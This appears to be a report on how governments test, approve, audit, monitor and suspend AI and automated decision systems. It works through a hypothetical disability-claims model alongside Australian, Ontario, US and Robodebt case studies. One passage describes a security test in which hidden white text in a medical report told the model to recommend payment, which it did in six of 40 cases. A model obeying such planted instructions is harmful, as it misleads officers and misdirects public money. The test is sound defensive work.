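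Suppose the benefits agency wants to buy a second model, which reads the medical reports that people send with disability claims. For each claim, the model recommends either paying or asking for a medical examination, which takes about eight weeks to arrange. An officer then decides.

Testing measures what the model does, such as how often it recommends an examination for someone who clearly qualifies. An impact assessment evaluates how that would affect people, such as by leaving them without income for eight weeks. Assurance is evidence, checked by someone other than the builder, that the model and its controls work as claimed. An audit usually comes later, when people outside the project examine whether the agency did what it should have.

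An agency needs all four. A test might show that the model is wrong for 3% of qualifying claimants, but not whether waiting would harm them. An impact assessment can describe the harm, but without a test the agency can only guess how common it will be.

British officials use some of these words differently. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) uses "testing" for checks on the whole system, including its interfaces, and "evaluation" for checks on the model inside it. The cross-government framework it announced, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), also uses "evaluation" to mean interpreting the evidence that tests produce. When a supplier says it has evaluated a model, the buyer should therefore ask exactly what it did.

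Public auditors can also demand evidence that a project team might prefer to withhold, a power that reviewers inside an agency rarely have. When the Australian National Audit Office examined the federal health department's use of AI, the department declined to hand over some information voluntarily, citing privacy and secrecy laws. The Auditor-General issued a formal notice, and the department agreed to provide the information.

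### From proposal to approval

The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian teams to begin by describing the problem without mentioning AI. The benefits agency receives 20,000 disability claims a year, 14,000 of them from people who clearly qualify. Its problem is that officers take 35 minutes to read each file and claimants wait too long. A shorter form for doctors might solve that for less money than a model. Under CDDO's reference model for UK departments, teams also state at the pilot stage what would make them stop or redesign the project, which is easier to do honestly before they have spent much money.

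The agency then checks its legal basis. If the law requires an officer to be satisfied that a claimant qualifies, the model can recommend but not decide. The agency also needs a right to use the data. Under Australian privacy law, an agency can generally put personal information into an AI system only for the main purpose it collected the information for, unless the person consents or another exception applies. Claimants sent in their medical reports to get a payment, so the agency should get separate legal advice on whether a supplier can use those reports to train a model.

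Data that is lawful to use can still be unsuitable. The agency's records of 60,000 past claims show what officers decided, including their mistakes, and a model trained on them would learn to repeat those mistakes. Claims that a second officer or a tribunal has reviewed would be better training data. The Digital Transformation Agency also warns that a model trained mostly on American data may not suit Australian conditions.

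The Australian impact assessment tool has two stages. The team first rates eight kinds of risk, and the highest rating becomes the overall one. If the team is unsure between two ratings, it should choose the higher. If every risk is low, the team can recommend stopping there, but an approving officer must agree. Otherwise the team must complete the second stage, a full assessment, or narrow the use until the risks are low, or abandon the use. A delay of eight weeks could seriously harm a disabled person with no savings, so this use needs the full assessment.

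The agency should decide what counts as a pass before it tests anything. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests acceptance criteria that are "specific, objective and verifiable". The agency knows from earlier checks that officers working alone wrongly send about 6% of qualifying claimants for an examination. It decides that the model's rate must not exceed 4% overall or 6% for any group.

It then tests the model alone on 1,000 past claims that the supplier has never seen and for which a panel of experienced officers has agreed the right answers. Of these, 700 come from people who qualify:

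| Type of medical report | Qualifying claimants | Wrongly sent for an examination | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 650 | 11 | 1.7% |
| Handwritten | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 700 | 21 | 3% |

The model passes overall but fails badly on handwritten reports. Even with a sample of only 50, its true error rate on these reports is unlikely to be below 11%. The agency therefore limits the model to typed reports, and officers will decide the other claims without it.

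Next, the agency tests the model with the people who will use it. Boban's example results from user tests include an average satisfaction score of 4.2 out of 5. Satisfaction is useful to know, but officers can like a model that makes their decisions worse. The agency therefore has 20 officers decide 50 old typed claims each, and shows them the model's recommendation for a randomly chosen half.

Without the recommendation, officers wrongly send 21 of 350 qualifying claimants for an examination, or 6%. With it, they send 14 of 350, or 4%. They also take 22 minutes per claim instead of 35. The time saved is clear, but the improvement in accuracy could be due to chance. The true effect might be anywhere from five percentage points better to one point worse. To detect a two-point improvement reliably, the agency would need about 1,900 qualifying claimants in each half, which is more than it can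 reasonably test before launch.

A pilot can supply more evidence, and the Digital Transformation Agency expects teams to plan one or explain why they don't need it. The Australian Government's National framework notes that a tightly controlled pilot may not reveal all the risks, while a looser one is harder to govern.

Security testers look for ways to misuse the model. Someone could add an instruction to recommend payment to a medical report, in white text that no officer would notice. This is called prompt injection. The testers try it on 40 reports and the model follows the instruction in six, so the supplier changes the software to remove hidden text and the testers try again. CDDO treats an unsolved prompt-injection risk as unacceptable at any risk tier. The security team should also check who can see the medical reports and whether the supplier keeps copies.

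An independent reviewer then examines the test data as well as the test report. The reviewer finds that 90 of the 650 typed claims came from people whose earlier claims were in the training data, and that the model got all 90 right. Excluding those claims raises its error rate from 1.7% to 2%, which is still within the limit, but the same mistake could have hidden a failure in another project.

Boban describes a test report that ends by recommending that the agency proceed, proceed with conditions or do more work. A separate record then documents the approval. For this model, the deputy agency head might sign a statement with these terms:

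- The agency may use the model on typed reports for six months, and an officer will decide every claim.
- At the rate in the user test, about 520 qualifying people a year will wrongly have to wait for an examination. The true number could plausibly be between 310 and 860.
- Officers working alone would make the same mistake for about 780 of these people, but the tests don't prove that the model reduces it.
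- Approval ends after six months unless the pilot shows that officers using the model do no worse than officers without it.

In the final section of the Australian tool, users give an overall residual risk rating and explain how controls reduced each risk. The deputy head's successor could learn very little from a rating of "low" alone, but could compare the signed numbers with what happened.

### How the main guidance compares

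Two other documents cover the same steps. The Digital Transformation Agency's voluntary *AI technical standard* divides its criteria into "required" ones, which an agency must satisfy to meet the standard, and "recommended" ones. It leaves risk identification and impact assessment to other processes. In the United States, GAO's 2021 accountability framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and includes questions that auditors can ask an agency.

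| Guidance | Main checks before use | Who checks or approves | Acceptable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Government's National framework | Purpose, likely impacts, data, a pilot and tests | Each government decides, with review bodies suggested for high-risk settings | No figure |
| Digital Transformation Agency's impact assessment tool | A risk screening, then data, testing, privacy, security and law if any risk is medium or high | An approving officer, and a governance body for high-risk uses | The agency sets its own criteria |
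| Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard | Technical practices for design, data, testing and deployment | Business leaders answer for deployment | Depends on the use |
| Boban's UK testing framework | Data, the model, the whole system, fairness, security and user tests | A governance group, with outside assessors where applicable | The department sets its own targets |
| CDDO's reference model | Evidence at four stages, from pilot to live service | A senior owner and an assurance board, with independent assurance for critical uses | Minimum figures for each tier |
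| US memorandum M-25-21 | Realistic tests and an impact assessment for high-impact uses | A reviewer in the agency who had no part in development, then an official who accepts the risk | No figure |
| GAO's accountability framework | Documented data, and tests of components and the whole system | Written so that auditors can also use it | No figure |
| Canada's directive | Tests for bias, legal consultation and expert peer review | Deputy head at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV | No figure |
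| EU AI Act | For most high-risk public uses, an assessment of who could be harmed and how to respond | The agency, which must notify a regulator of the result | An "appropriate" level of accuracy |

Under all the guidance, an agency should know why it wants the model, test it before relying on it, examine uses that could do more harm more closely, and name someone accountable for the result. The differences are mostly about independence and timing.

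Canada has the strictest publication rule. For systems at Level II or above, qualified experts must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. A department is likely to take criticism more seriously if claimants' lawyers can read it. The American reviewer works inside the agency, so will probably know the service better but may find it harder to tell a senior colleague that a project isn't ready. The EU's fundamental rights assessment goes to a regulator, but it relies on the agency's own account of the risks.

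British and American guidance conflict over pilots. CDDO requires privacy and equality assessments before any real user uses a service. M-25-21 allows a limited pilot without all the usual safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. The American rule makes it easier to gather evidence, but people can still lose income during a pilot. For the disability model, the privacy and impact assessments should come before the pilot, because the pilot would use real claimants' medical records.

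It can also be unclear who makes the final decision. CDDO gives the departmental assurance board the power to approve a launch in one place, but elsewhere makes the senior responsible owner accountable for that decision and lists the board as a body to consult. A department that adopts the model should choose which of them decides before they disagree.

### How much error is acceptable

CDDO is the exception in giving figures. Departments can set stricter limits, but need approval from an AI governance board to relax them:

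| Measure | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Largest accuracy gap between protected groups | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Largest share of unsupported claims in generated text | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

These minimums are useful for rejecting a poor model quickly, but a model can pass them and still cause too much harm. Sorting benefit claims is a high-risk use, so 92% accuracy would be enough to pass. On the agency's 200,000 ordinary claims a year, that would allow 16,000 wrong recommendations. The agency's existing model is 98% accurate, which is above the minimum for critical uses, but it leads to 2,400 wrong decisions when the limit is 500.

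Accuracy is also misleading when a model is meant to detect something rare. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a model that never flags anyone is 99% accurate and catches no fraud. The agency needs separate limits for missed fraud and for honest people flagged. The limit on gaps between groups is more helpful, but it covers protected groups such as ethnic minorities. It would not have exposed the problem with handwritten reports unless someone had compared them with typed ones.

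The other documents leave more to judgement. The Digital Transformation Agency advises aiming for "a very high level of accuracy" in high-stakes decisions but does not define it. One figure would not suit every use, since a 5% error rate may be harmless for sorting letters and terrible for stopping payments. But without any figure, the team that wants to launch a model can choose an error limit the model already meets. A central rule could let each agency set its own limit but require it to record that limit before testing, along with the error rate of the current process.

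### The audit of Australia's health department

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, pays benefits for services from doctors and other providers. A 2023 review estimated that fraud and other non-compliance by providers cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion. In 2024–25 the federal health department raised debts of only about $44.7 million from 3,779 identified Medicare cases, so it had good reason to seek better ways to detect non-compliance.

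In August 2023 the department began building a system to search providers' claims for suspicious patterns. The department classed one of the system's six models as AI, and that model ran from July 2024 to December 2025. In September 2026 the Australian National Audit Office reported that the department's arrangements for managing AI were "largely effective" overall, but only "partly effective" for this kind of work.

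The department first assessed the system's risks in November 2024, four months after the AI model went live, while taking part in a trial of the government's new impact assessment tool. It rated the ethical risk low, even though the system used personal information. In the trial, a low rating meant staff could skip the second stage, so they never considered its questions on law, privacy and the suitability of the data. The department did not seek legal advice.

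A draft privacy assessment in May 2026 instead identified high-risk factors, because the system used personal information to profile people or predict their behaviour. The department's cybersecurity teams had not known the system was operating, and nobody had completed a cybersecurity risk assessment.

Most of these checks were not yet compulsory under the government's AI policy when the department built the system. But the case shows a weakness in any two-stage assessment, because a team that rates one risk too low at the start can skip the later questions that could expose the mistake. The current version of the tool rates privacy and security in the first stage, but a team that rates everything low can still skip the detailed questions on data and testing.

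The auditors found that the department knew where its data came from, saved a copy of the data at each run and could reproduce the models' outputs. But it had not formally documented why it chose the AI model or how it trained the model, and it had no measure of fairness. Some managers approved models only verbally. Until early 2026 the software did not fully enforce approval of changes, and the department found that staff had put some changes into use without technical approval or testing.

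By August 2025 the AI model had flagged 597 potential matters. Staff had reviewed 82 and judged 18 (22%) to be correct. The rates for the other models ranged from 6% to 87%, but the department told the auditors that such comparisons are inappropriate because the models look for different behaviour. About 80% of the providers that the AI model flagged had not come up in any other model. If the 82 reviewed matters were typical, the 515 unreviewed ones would have included roughly 75 to 165 more correct ones. If staff had started with the strongest cases, the number would be lower.

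The AI model helped to find eight matters, worth an estimated $5.25 million, that went forward for preliminary analysis. By February 2026 staff had analysed five of them, confirming one as potential fraud and four as potential non-compliance, and had referred all five for investigation or audit. The department had not yet recovered any money. Other models had also helped to find the eight matters, so nobody could tell how much the AI model had contributed. Nobody had calculated what the system cost.

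The department developed the AI model because a simpler search found more suspicious providers than staff could check. In December 2025 it dropped the model for much the same reason, calling it a "drain on the resources". It switched to a logistic regression, whose threshold lets staff control how many providers it selects. The department did not compare how well the two models worked, or the number of flags with the staff available. Managers could have roughly estimated the workload before launch from the prototype's output and the time needed for each check.

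The department describes the new model, a logistic regression, as "non-AI", but it is still an AI model by the test of inference and raises similar questions about privacy and fairness. The label matters because, according to the auditors, the department will have to register the system under the government's AI policy only if it uses an "AI-enabled" model again.

The department's wider records were also concerning. In April 2026 all 55 of its registered AI uses were rated low risk, and the department found that the impact assessments for 22 in-scope uses had not been properly approved. A stocktake in June found ten unapproved AI tools and nine machine-learning uses that needed further assessment. The division that ran the fraud models had no members on the department's main AI committees. The department agreed to all three of the auditors' recommendations, which included considering legal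 risks and making sure staff follow the approval process.

A few months earlier, the same auditors had reported on IP Australia, the patents agency, in their first audit of specific AI systems against the technical standard. They rated IP Australia more highly than the health department's fraud work. IP Australia also had a backlog of unassessed tools, but its expert panel could send a proposal back, so a project officer's rating wasn't the only safeguard. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the health department, because most of the patent tools the panel assessed were low risk.

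### Supplier tests in Ontario

An agency that buys a model often has to start with the supplier's test results. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the Canadian province handled such results for a facial recognition service that will check residents' identities when they register for online government services.

One supplier report from 2022 covered 214 people and described the group as "too small". Another from 2023 tested whether the system could detect fake faces, but only on people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The responsible ministry did not challenge these gaps and, at the time of the audit, had no plan for more representative tests.

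A small sample can miss a serious problem. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a representative sample of 214 people would include about 11 of its members. The system could accept all 11 even if its true rejection rate for that minority were as high as about 24%. The ministry has since told the auditors that it is introducing the service in phases, testing it with a more diverse group of users and offering alternatives such as in-person service.

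The province also approved 20 suppliers of "AI scribes", which turn conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes. Evaluators gave every supplier the same two simulated recordings. All 20 products made mistakes. Nine invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

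The tests had little effect on the result because accurate notes counted for only 4% of the score, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Suppliers needed 371 out of 530 points, with no minimum for any criterion, so a supplier could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias control and still passed with up to 437 points. Suppliers also produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

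The evaluators did find the errors, so the scoring was a bigger failure than the testing. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight and setting minimum scores for them. The officials running the purchase had also relied heavily on suppliers' declarations, and 11 of the 20 suppliers had not submitted an outside security audit or certificate. Doctors are supposed to check each note, but the software didn't have to make them confirm that they had.

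### Whether assessments are only paperwork

A common objection to this guidance is that teams will fill in the forms to get approval and then build what they had already planned. If so, each new requirement would add work without making anyone safer, and might leave less time for real tests.

The audits offer plenty of support for this. The auditors found no changes resulting from the health department's 2024 assessment, and staff at Australia's tax office skipped many compulsory ethics assessments. In February 2025, the health department's internal auditors recommended preparing for AI incidents. The department closed the recommendation that November, promising quarterly reports on AI incidents to its IT committees. It later told the Australian National Audit Office that there were no such reports because it didn't use AI to manage incidents. The department had confused incidents that AI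 might cause with the use of AI to manage incidents.

There is also evidence that reviews can stop or change a project. In March 2024 Services Australia, which pays Medicare claims, proposed using AI to detect fraud and non-compliance. A joint board declined to endorse the proposal and asked for a better model, though budget timing may have influenced that decision as much as safety did. In January 2026 Services Australia said it was still not using AI to monitor providers. But the health department's own AI model went live only four months after the board's refusal, with no consistent record of who in the business had approved it.

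The health department made many of its improvements during the audit, including drafting a privacy assessment and making approval compulsory for changes to the fraud system. The Australian National Audit Office says it isn't clear whether the audit caused them. Even if the audit did prompt the privacy assessment, one drafted almost two years after launch is a poor substitute for one done beforehand.

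In these cases, reviews made a difference when someone outside the project could reject it or demand better evidence. Forms that a team completed and approved for itself had much less effect. There are only a handful of cases, and auditors tend to write about failures, so the cases can't show how often assessments work. But they suggest that an agency with limited time should arrange a real test and an independent reviewer before adding more questions to a form.

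The effort should also match the possible harm. Testing the disability model with officers takes about 475 hours, or nearly 13 weeks of one person's time. That much testing is reasonable for a model that could leave hundreds of disabled people waiting for money, but not for one that sorts letters. Thirty of the health department's 55 registered uses involved Microsoft Copilot, and the department could probably have covered the most routine of those 30 with one shared assessment.

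An agency can check whether its assessments have any effect by recording what each one changed. For the disability model, the record would show that the agency excluded handwritten reports, removed hidden text and limited the approval to six months. If 55 assessments in a row produce a low rating and no changes, the agency has good reason to regrade a sample of them.

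## Monitoring a model in use and suspending it

Tests on old claims can justify approving a model, but they can't show how it will perform after a change in the law, a new application form or a supplier's update. The agency therefore has to keep measuring the model's performance and decide in advance which results would lead it to suspend the model.

*Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026) compared four frameworks that UK departments often encounter, including the EU's AI Act and the UK's AI Playbook, and found that they cover the period before launch most thoroughly. The paper recommends recording a baseline in the first weeks of live use, with a normal range for each measure and a limit that triggers an alert. No evidence from a working service supports this proposal yet, but the reasoning is sound. If a benefits model recommends refusing 9% of claims in its first month and 14% in its sixth,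 staff will notice the rise only if they recorded the first figure. But a baseline can make an early fault look normal, so staff should also compare results with the approved limits.

### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because each can change for harmless reasons:

| Measure | Possible warning | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for each group, from a random sample | Errors double among part-time workers | Chance, if the sample includes few of them |
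| Inputs | Part-time workers rise from 10% to 18% of claimants | Seasonal work |
| Outputs | Recommended refusals rise from 9% to 14% | A new rule excludes more people |
| Override rates by office and officer | One office overrides 8% of recommendations and another 0.1% | The offices handle different kinds of claim |
| Complaints and successful appeals | Several people win on the same ground | A charity has begun helping people to appeal |
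| Near misses | Officers stop ten wrong letters in a week | Staff have become better at reporting them |

Drift can begin in the inputs. Suppose the benefits model is wrong on 6% of claims from part-time workers and 1.5% of other claims. If part-time workers rise from 10% to 18% of claimants, the overall error rate rises from about 2% to 2.3%, or roughly 700 more wrong recommendations a year, even though the model hasn't changed. Staff can see this drift within days by counting claims from each group. But if the law on part-time earnings changes, the same inputs should lead to different answers, and staff can find the problem only by checking the model's answers.

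A near miss is an error that happened to cause no harm, such as a flood forecast that was a metre too low on a night when the rain stopped early. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, so they can reveal a fault sooner. Staff should be able to report one in a minute or two, without fear of blame, to someone outside the team that runs the model. The report should include the model's version and the number of other cases the same fault could have affected.

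### Very low and very high override rates

An office that almost never overrides the model may be approving its recommendations without reading them, but its claims may also be simple, or the model may have improved. An office that overrides the model very often may have found a real fault in it, or may have a manager who distrusts it. Either pattern is a reason to review the claims, but neither proves that anyone has made a mistake.

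Figures for one officer are also unreliable over short periods. Each of the agency's 50 officers decides about 333 claims a month. If officers override 2% of recommendations on average, each would override about seven a month, but chance alone could easily make one officer's count two or 12.

The agency should investigate offices with very many overrides differently from those with very few. In an office with many, a colleague can decide 50 of the overridden claims again without seeing the earlier answers. In an office with few, planted errors are a better test, because a sample of 50 accepted recommendations would probably include no more than one or two errors.

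### How many cases to check

If staff check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, the model may still make some. When the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 outputs the limit is about 1%, because a model with that error rate would make no errors in a sample of that size only about 5% of the time.

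An error limit of 1% is too loose for the benefits agency. On 200,000 claims a year it would allow 2,000 wrong decisions, and the agency's tolerance is 500, or 0.25%. To show that the error rate was probably within tolerance, staff would need to find no errors in a sample of 1,200 decisions. Even if the true rate were half the tolerance, that would happen only about 22% of the time. Combining the monthly samples of 1,000 is more practical. If a year's 12,000 decisions included 15 errors, the true rate would probably be below 0.2%.

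The rule of three assumes that the sample is random and that the checkers recognise every error. If they miss a fifth of errors, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate is probably below 1.25%. Small groups need their own samples, because a group that makes up 5% of claimants would supply only about 15 of the 300 claims.

### Cases the model doesn't flag

An agency that investigates only flagged cases can't tell what the model misses. Suppose a model ranks 10,000 claims, officers check the top 500, and 200 turn out to be false. The agency knows that its success rate is 40%, but not how many of the other 9,500 claims are false.

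The agency can find out by also checking 300 of the 9,500 at random. If six of these are false, the model has missed about 190 false claims and caught only about half of the total. This estimate is rough, since the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 410, but without the sample the agency would have no estimate. Officers can do these checks after payment so that they don't delay anyone's money.

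A random sample also helps when developers retrain the model. If the model stops flagging self-employed people, officers will stop finding false claims among them. Developers who use only the investigated cases may then teach the next version that self-employed people never make false claims.

For a flood agency, the unflagged cases are the hours when the model forecasts no flood. Floods are too rare for the agency to estimate quickly how many the model misses. Even if the model forecast all 15 floods in five years, its true miss rate could be as high as 18%. The agency can learn more by comparing the forecast river level with the gauge reading every hour, including on days without a flood.

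### What appeals can show

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of a model's error rate. If 10,000 people are refused, 300 appeal and 120 win, the agency knows that at least 120 refusals were wrong. It doesn't know how many of the 9,700 people who didn't appeal were also wrongly refused. Some of them may have been too ill to appeal or too confused by the refusal letter.

The reasons appeals succeed are more useful than the number that succeed. If a tribunal finds that an officer misread one payslip, the agency can correct that claim. But if it finds that the method of calculation is unlawful, every decision that used the method is in doubt, even if only one person appealed. Someone should therefore read each ruling and check whether its reasoning applies to other cases.

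### Writing a suspension rule

An agency should write its suspension rule before anything goes wrong, because managers facing a backlog will find reasons to wait. When a result meets the trigger, suspension should be automatic unless a senior official signs a reason for continuing. The rules below assume that the benefits agency has brought its model within tolerance and a new fault then appears:

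| Part of the rule | Benefits model | Flood forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Six or more unnoticed errors in the monthly sample for two months running, or ten in one month; a ruling or legal advice that the method is unlawful; two months without a sample | The river rises 30 cm above the forecast range twice in a month; the model performs worse than the charts; gauge data stops arriving |
| Who acts at once | The head of claims processing, or the technical lead in an emergency | The duty officer |
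| Partial suspension | Officers decide claims from the affected group without the model | The agency stops relying on the model for one river |
| Full suspension | Officers decide every claim without it | Forecasters use charts, cameras and gauges everywhere |
| Fallback | Officers pay any undisputed amount while claims wait | The agency warns residents if either the charts or the model points to a flood, until the charts alone are safer |
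| Notice | Staff the same day; affected claimants within two weeks, with a way to get help | Emergency services at once; residents if warnings will be later or less precise |
| Past decisions | Stop collecting related debts, decide affected claims again and repay people without making them apply | Rerun old forecasts, and review any road closures or evacuation plans that relied on them |
| Restart | The repaired model passes its launch tests and the cases that exposed the fault, then handles a tenth of claims for a month | The repaired model beats the charts on past floods and runs beside them through several storms |

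The benefits trigger rarely stops a good model. A model exactly at its tolerance would produce six or more errors two months running only about once in 47 years, while one causing 2,400 wrong decisions a year would do so in about 96% of two-month periods. But each month of waiting at that rate adds another 200 wrong decisions, so a sudden jump to ten errors is also a trigger. So is two months without a sample, because otherwise an agency could keep a bad model running by not measuring it.

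A partial suspension is often easier to sustain than a full one. Suppose an officer takes 25 minutes to decide a claim with the model and 35 without it. Suspending the model for every claim would require the equivalent of 20 extra officers, but suspending it only for part-time workers, who make up 18% of claimants, would require about four.

Correcting past decisions depends on good records. If the fault began three months earlier, the agency would have decided about 9,000 claims from part-time workers since then. Suppose it cut or refused 1,000 of them. Deciding those again would take four officers about a month if the agency had kept the inputs and the version of the model used for each claim. Without those records, it might have to reopen all 50,000 claims from the period.

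Suspending a faulty flood model can be risky because the alternative may be worse. Suppose the model normally misses one flood in 20, a fault raises that to one in ten, and forecasters using charts miss one in eight. Over 40 floods, the faulty model would miss four on average and the forecasters five. The agency should repair the model urgently but keep using it alongside the charts until it is fixed. Warning residents whenever either method predicts a flood would produce more false alarms but fewer missed floods. The reduction in missed floods would be smaller if both methods use the same gauges, because they may then miss the same floods.

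### Keeping the fallback usable

Staff can take over from a suspended model only if they can still do the job without it. Officers who always see a recommendation may become slower and less accurate when they don't have one, and new recruits may never have decided a claim alone.

The benefits agency could hide the model's recommendation on one in 20 claims, chosen at random. At ten extra minutes each, this would take about 2% of officers' time. It would also give executives an up-to-date error rate for officers working alone, which they need to decide whether the model is still an improvement. In the flood agency, duty officers could write their own forecast before opening the model's, and the agency could run a yearly storm exercise with the model switched off. If staff do badly in the exercise, the agency should correct the fallback in its risk register, because it can no longer assume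 that it can switch the model off safely.

### American and Australian requirements

A memorandum from the Executive Office of the President requires US agencies to monitor high-impact uses with tests and periodic human review "where feasible". Monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its data or setting. Agencies must also let staff and the public send feedback where appropriate. If a high-impact use isn't performing at "an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it complies. If the agency can't properly reduce the risks, it must stop the use. The memorandum doesn't define an appropriate level, and its minimum practices don't include reporting incidents outside the agency.

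The Australian Government's policy includes safety reporting and incident management in its operational requirements, and requires review of high-risk uses. An agency in either country still needs its own triggers.

### What US agencies did at the 2026 deadline

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI uses or safely stop those uses. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported what happened in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

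Some agencies said they had complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. NASA also said it had removed non-compliant uses, but according to its inventory, its one high-impact use had no completed independent review and staff were still developing ways to monitor it.

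The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not published an update. Before the deadline, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

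Homeland Security published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the missing information. But it had downgraded a tool that checks travellers' identities without giving a reason, and deleted the entries about the tool's safeguards. It had also moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a use from the minimum practices. The department retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond, but the inventory doesn't show whether it did so because of the new rules.

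The health department rated only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 59% of uses at Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* It had presumed 13 others were high-impact, then decided they weren't. One of those 13 extracts information about parents separated from their children at the border, and the department had labelled it "safety-impacting" a year earlier.

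FedScoop found only one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy had already classified as not high-impact. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances". Waivers were probably rare partly because reclassifying a use takes less work than justifying a waiver and confirming it every year.

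The deadline made some agencies review, document or retire their tools. But the inventories don't show whether the downgrades were justified, and an agency could comply by changing a tool's label without making the tool safer.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government ignoring warnings about an automated system. The software applied a formula that people had written, not one learned from data, so it was not AI. It still needed the same monitoring and suspension rules as an AI model.

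The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, began the scheme with pilots in 2015 and put it fully online in September 2016. The software compared the income people had reported with what their employers had told the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, it spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then billed the person for any apparent overpayment.

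The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year would make it look as if she earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and she could receive a bill for benefits she was entitled to.

The department had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). People had to disprove debts up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

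The warnings began before the scheme did. The Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) gives the dates of most of them, and each would have met an ordinary written trigger:

| Date | Warning | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Just over 95% of averaged debts in an internal analysis differed from the manual calculation | Error rate above the limit | The department pressed on |
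| 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Legal doubt about the method | The proposal to Cabinet left out any mention of averaging |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot didn't respond | A key assumption proves wrong | A draft brief on the results did not go forward to the department's head |
| January 2017 | The online system had used averaging to charge 99,404 people, 76% of those it covered | A supposed last resort becomes routine | A partial suspension |
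| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful | A ruling against the method | No appeal and no change |
| August 2018 | Outside lawyers gave draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Legal advice against the method | Nobody had the advice finalised |

The 95% figure includes small differences as well as large ones, but it would have exceeded any reasonable limit. Staff also reported problems. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised them with her managers in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017.

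The department disclosed that about 80% of its initial letters had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because many of the debts were wrong. To measure it, the department needed to recalculate a random sample of debts from payslips.

From February to August 2017, the department stopped applying averaged income to people who had received a letter but hadn't started or finished their review. It also added a manual step before the software could calculate an averaged debt. But the formula itself was wrong, so a person applying it got the same wrong answer. In the following three financial years, the department still used averaging in about 52% to 66% of debts. Averaging would have stayed off if the department had been required to show that it produced accurate debts on a test sample before restarting it.

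Tribunal members kept overturning debts calculated by income averaging. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript of a minister's remarks, cites the Commission's count of at least 424 tribunal cases on averaging. The department corrected the individual debts but kept using the formula for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so appealing would have made the rulings public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

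Legal challenges in the Federal Court forced a decision. The Solicitor-General advised on 24 September 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt, but the responsible minister did not receive the advice until 29 October. On 19 November, 32 months after the tribunal's ruling of March 2017, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion. It later wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion and refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people who had already paid, an average of roughly $1,960 each. Refunds could not undo all the harm. Two young men caught up in the scheme had died by suicide, and their mothers gave evidence to the Commission. The department had reviewed some deaths individually, but those reviews did not lead it to examine the whole scheme.

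A written trigger for suspension might not have been enough. The Commission found that officials had misled Cabinet and concealed legal advice from the Ombudsman, and officials willing to do that could also have ignored it. An agency should therefore send any result that meets a trigger to someone outside the program's chain of command, such as the agency's audit committee or the public auditor.

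The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several changes that would make warnings harder to suppress. It said agencies should have a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to senior officials, and should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why not. It also said managers should review and respond to feedback from frontline staff, and asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.
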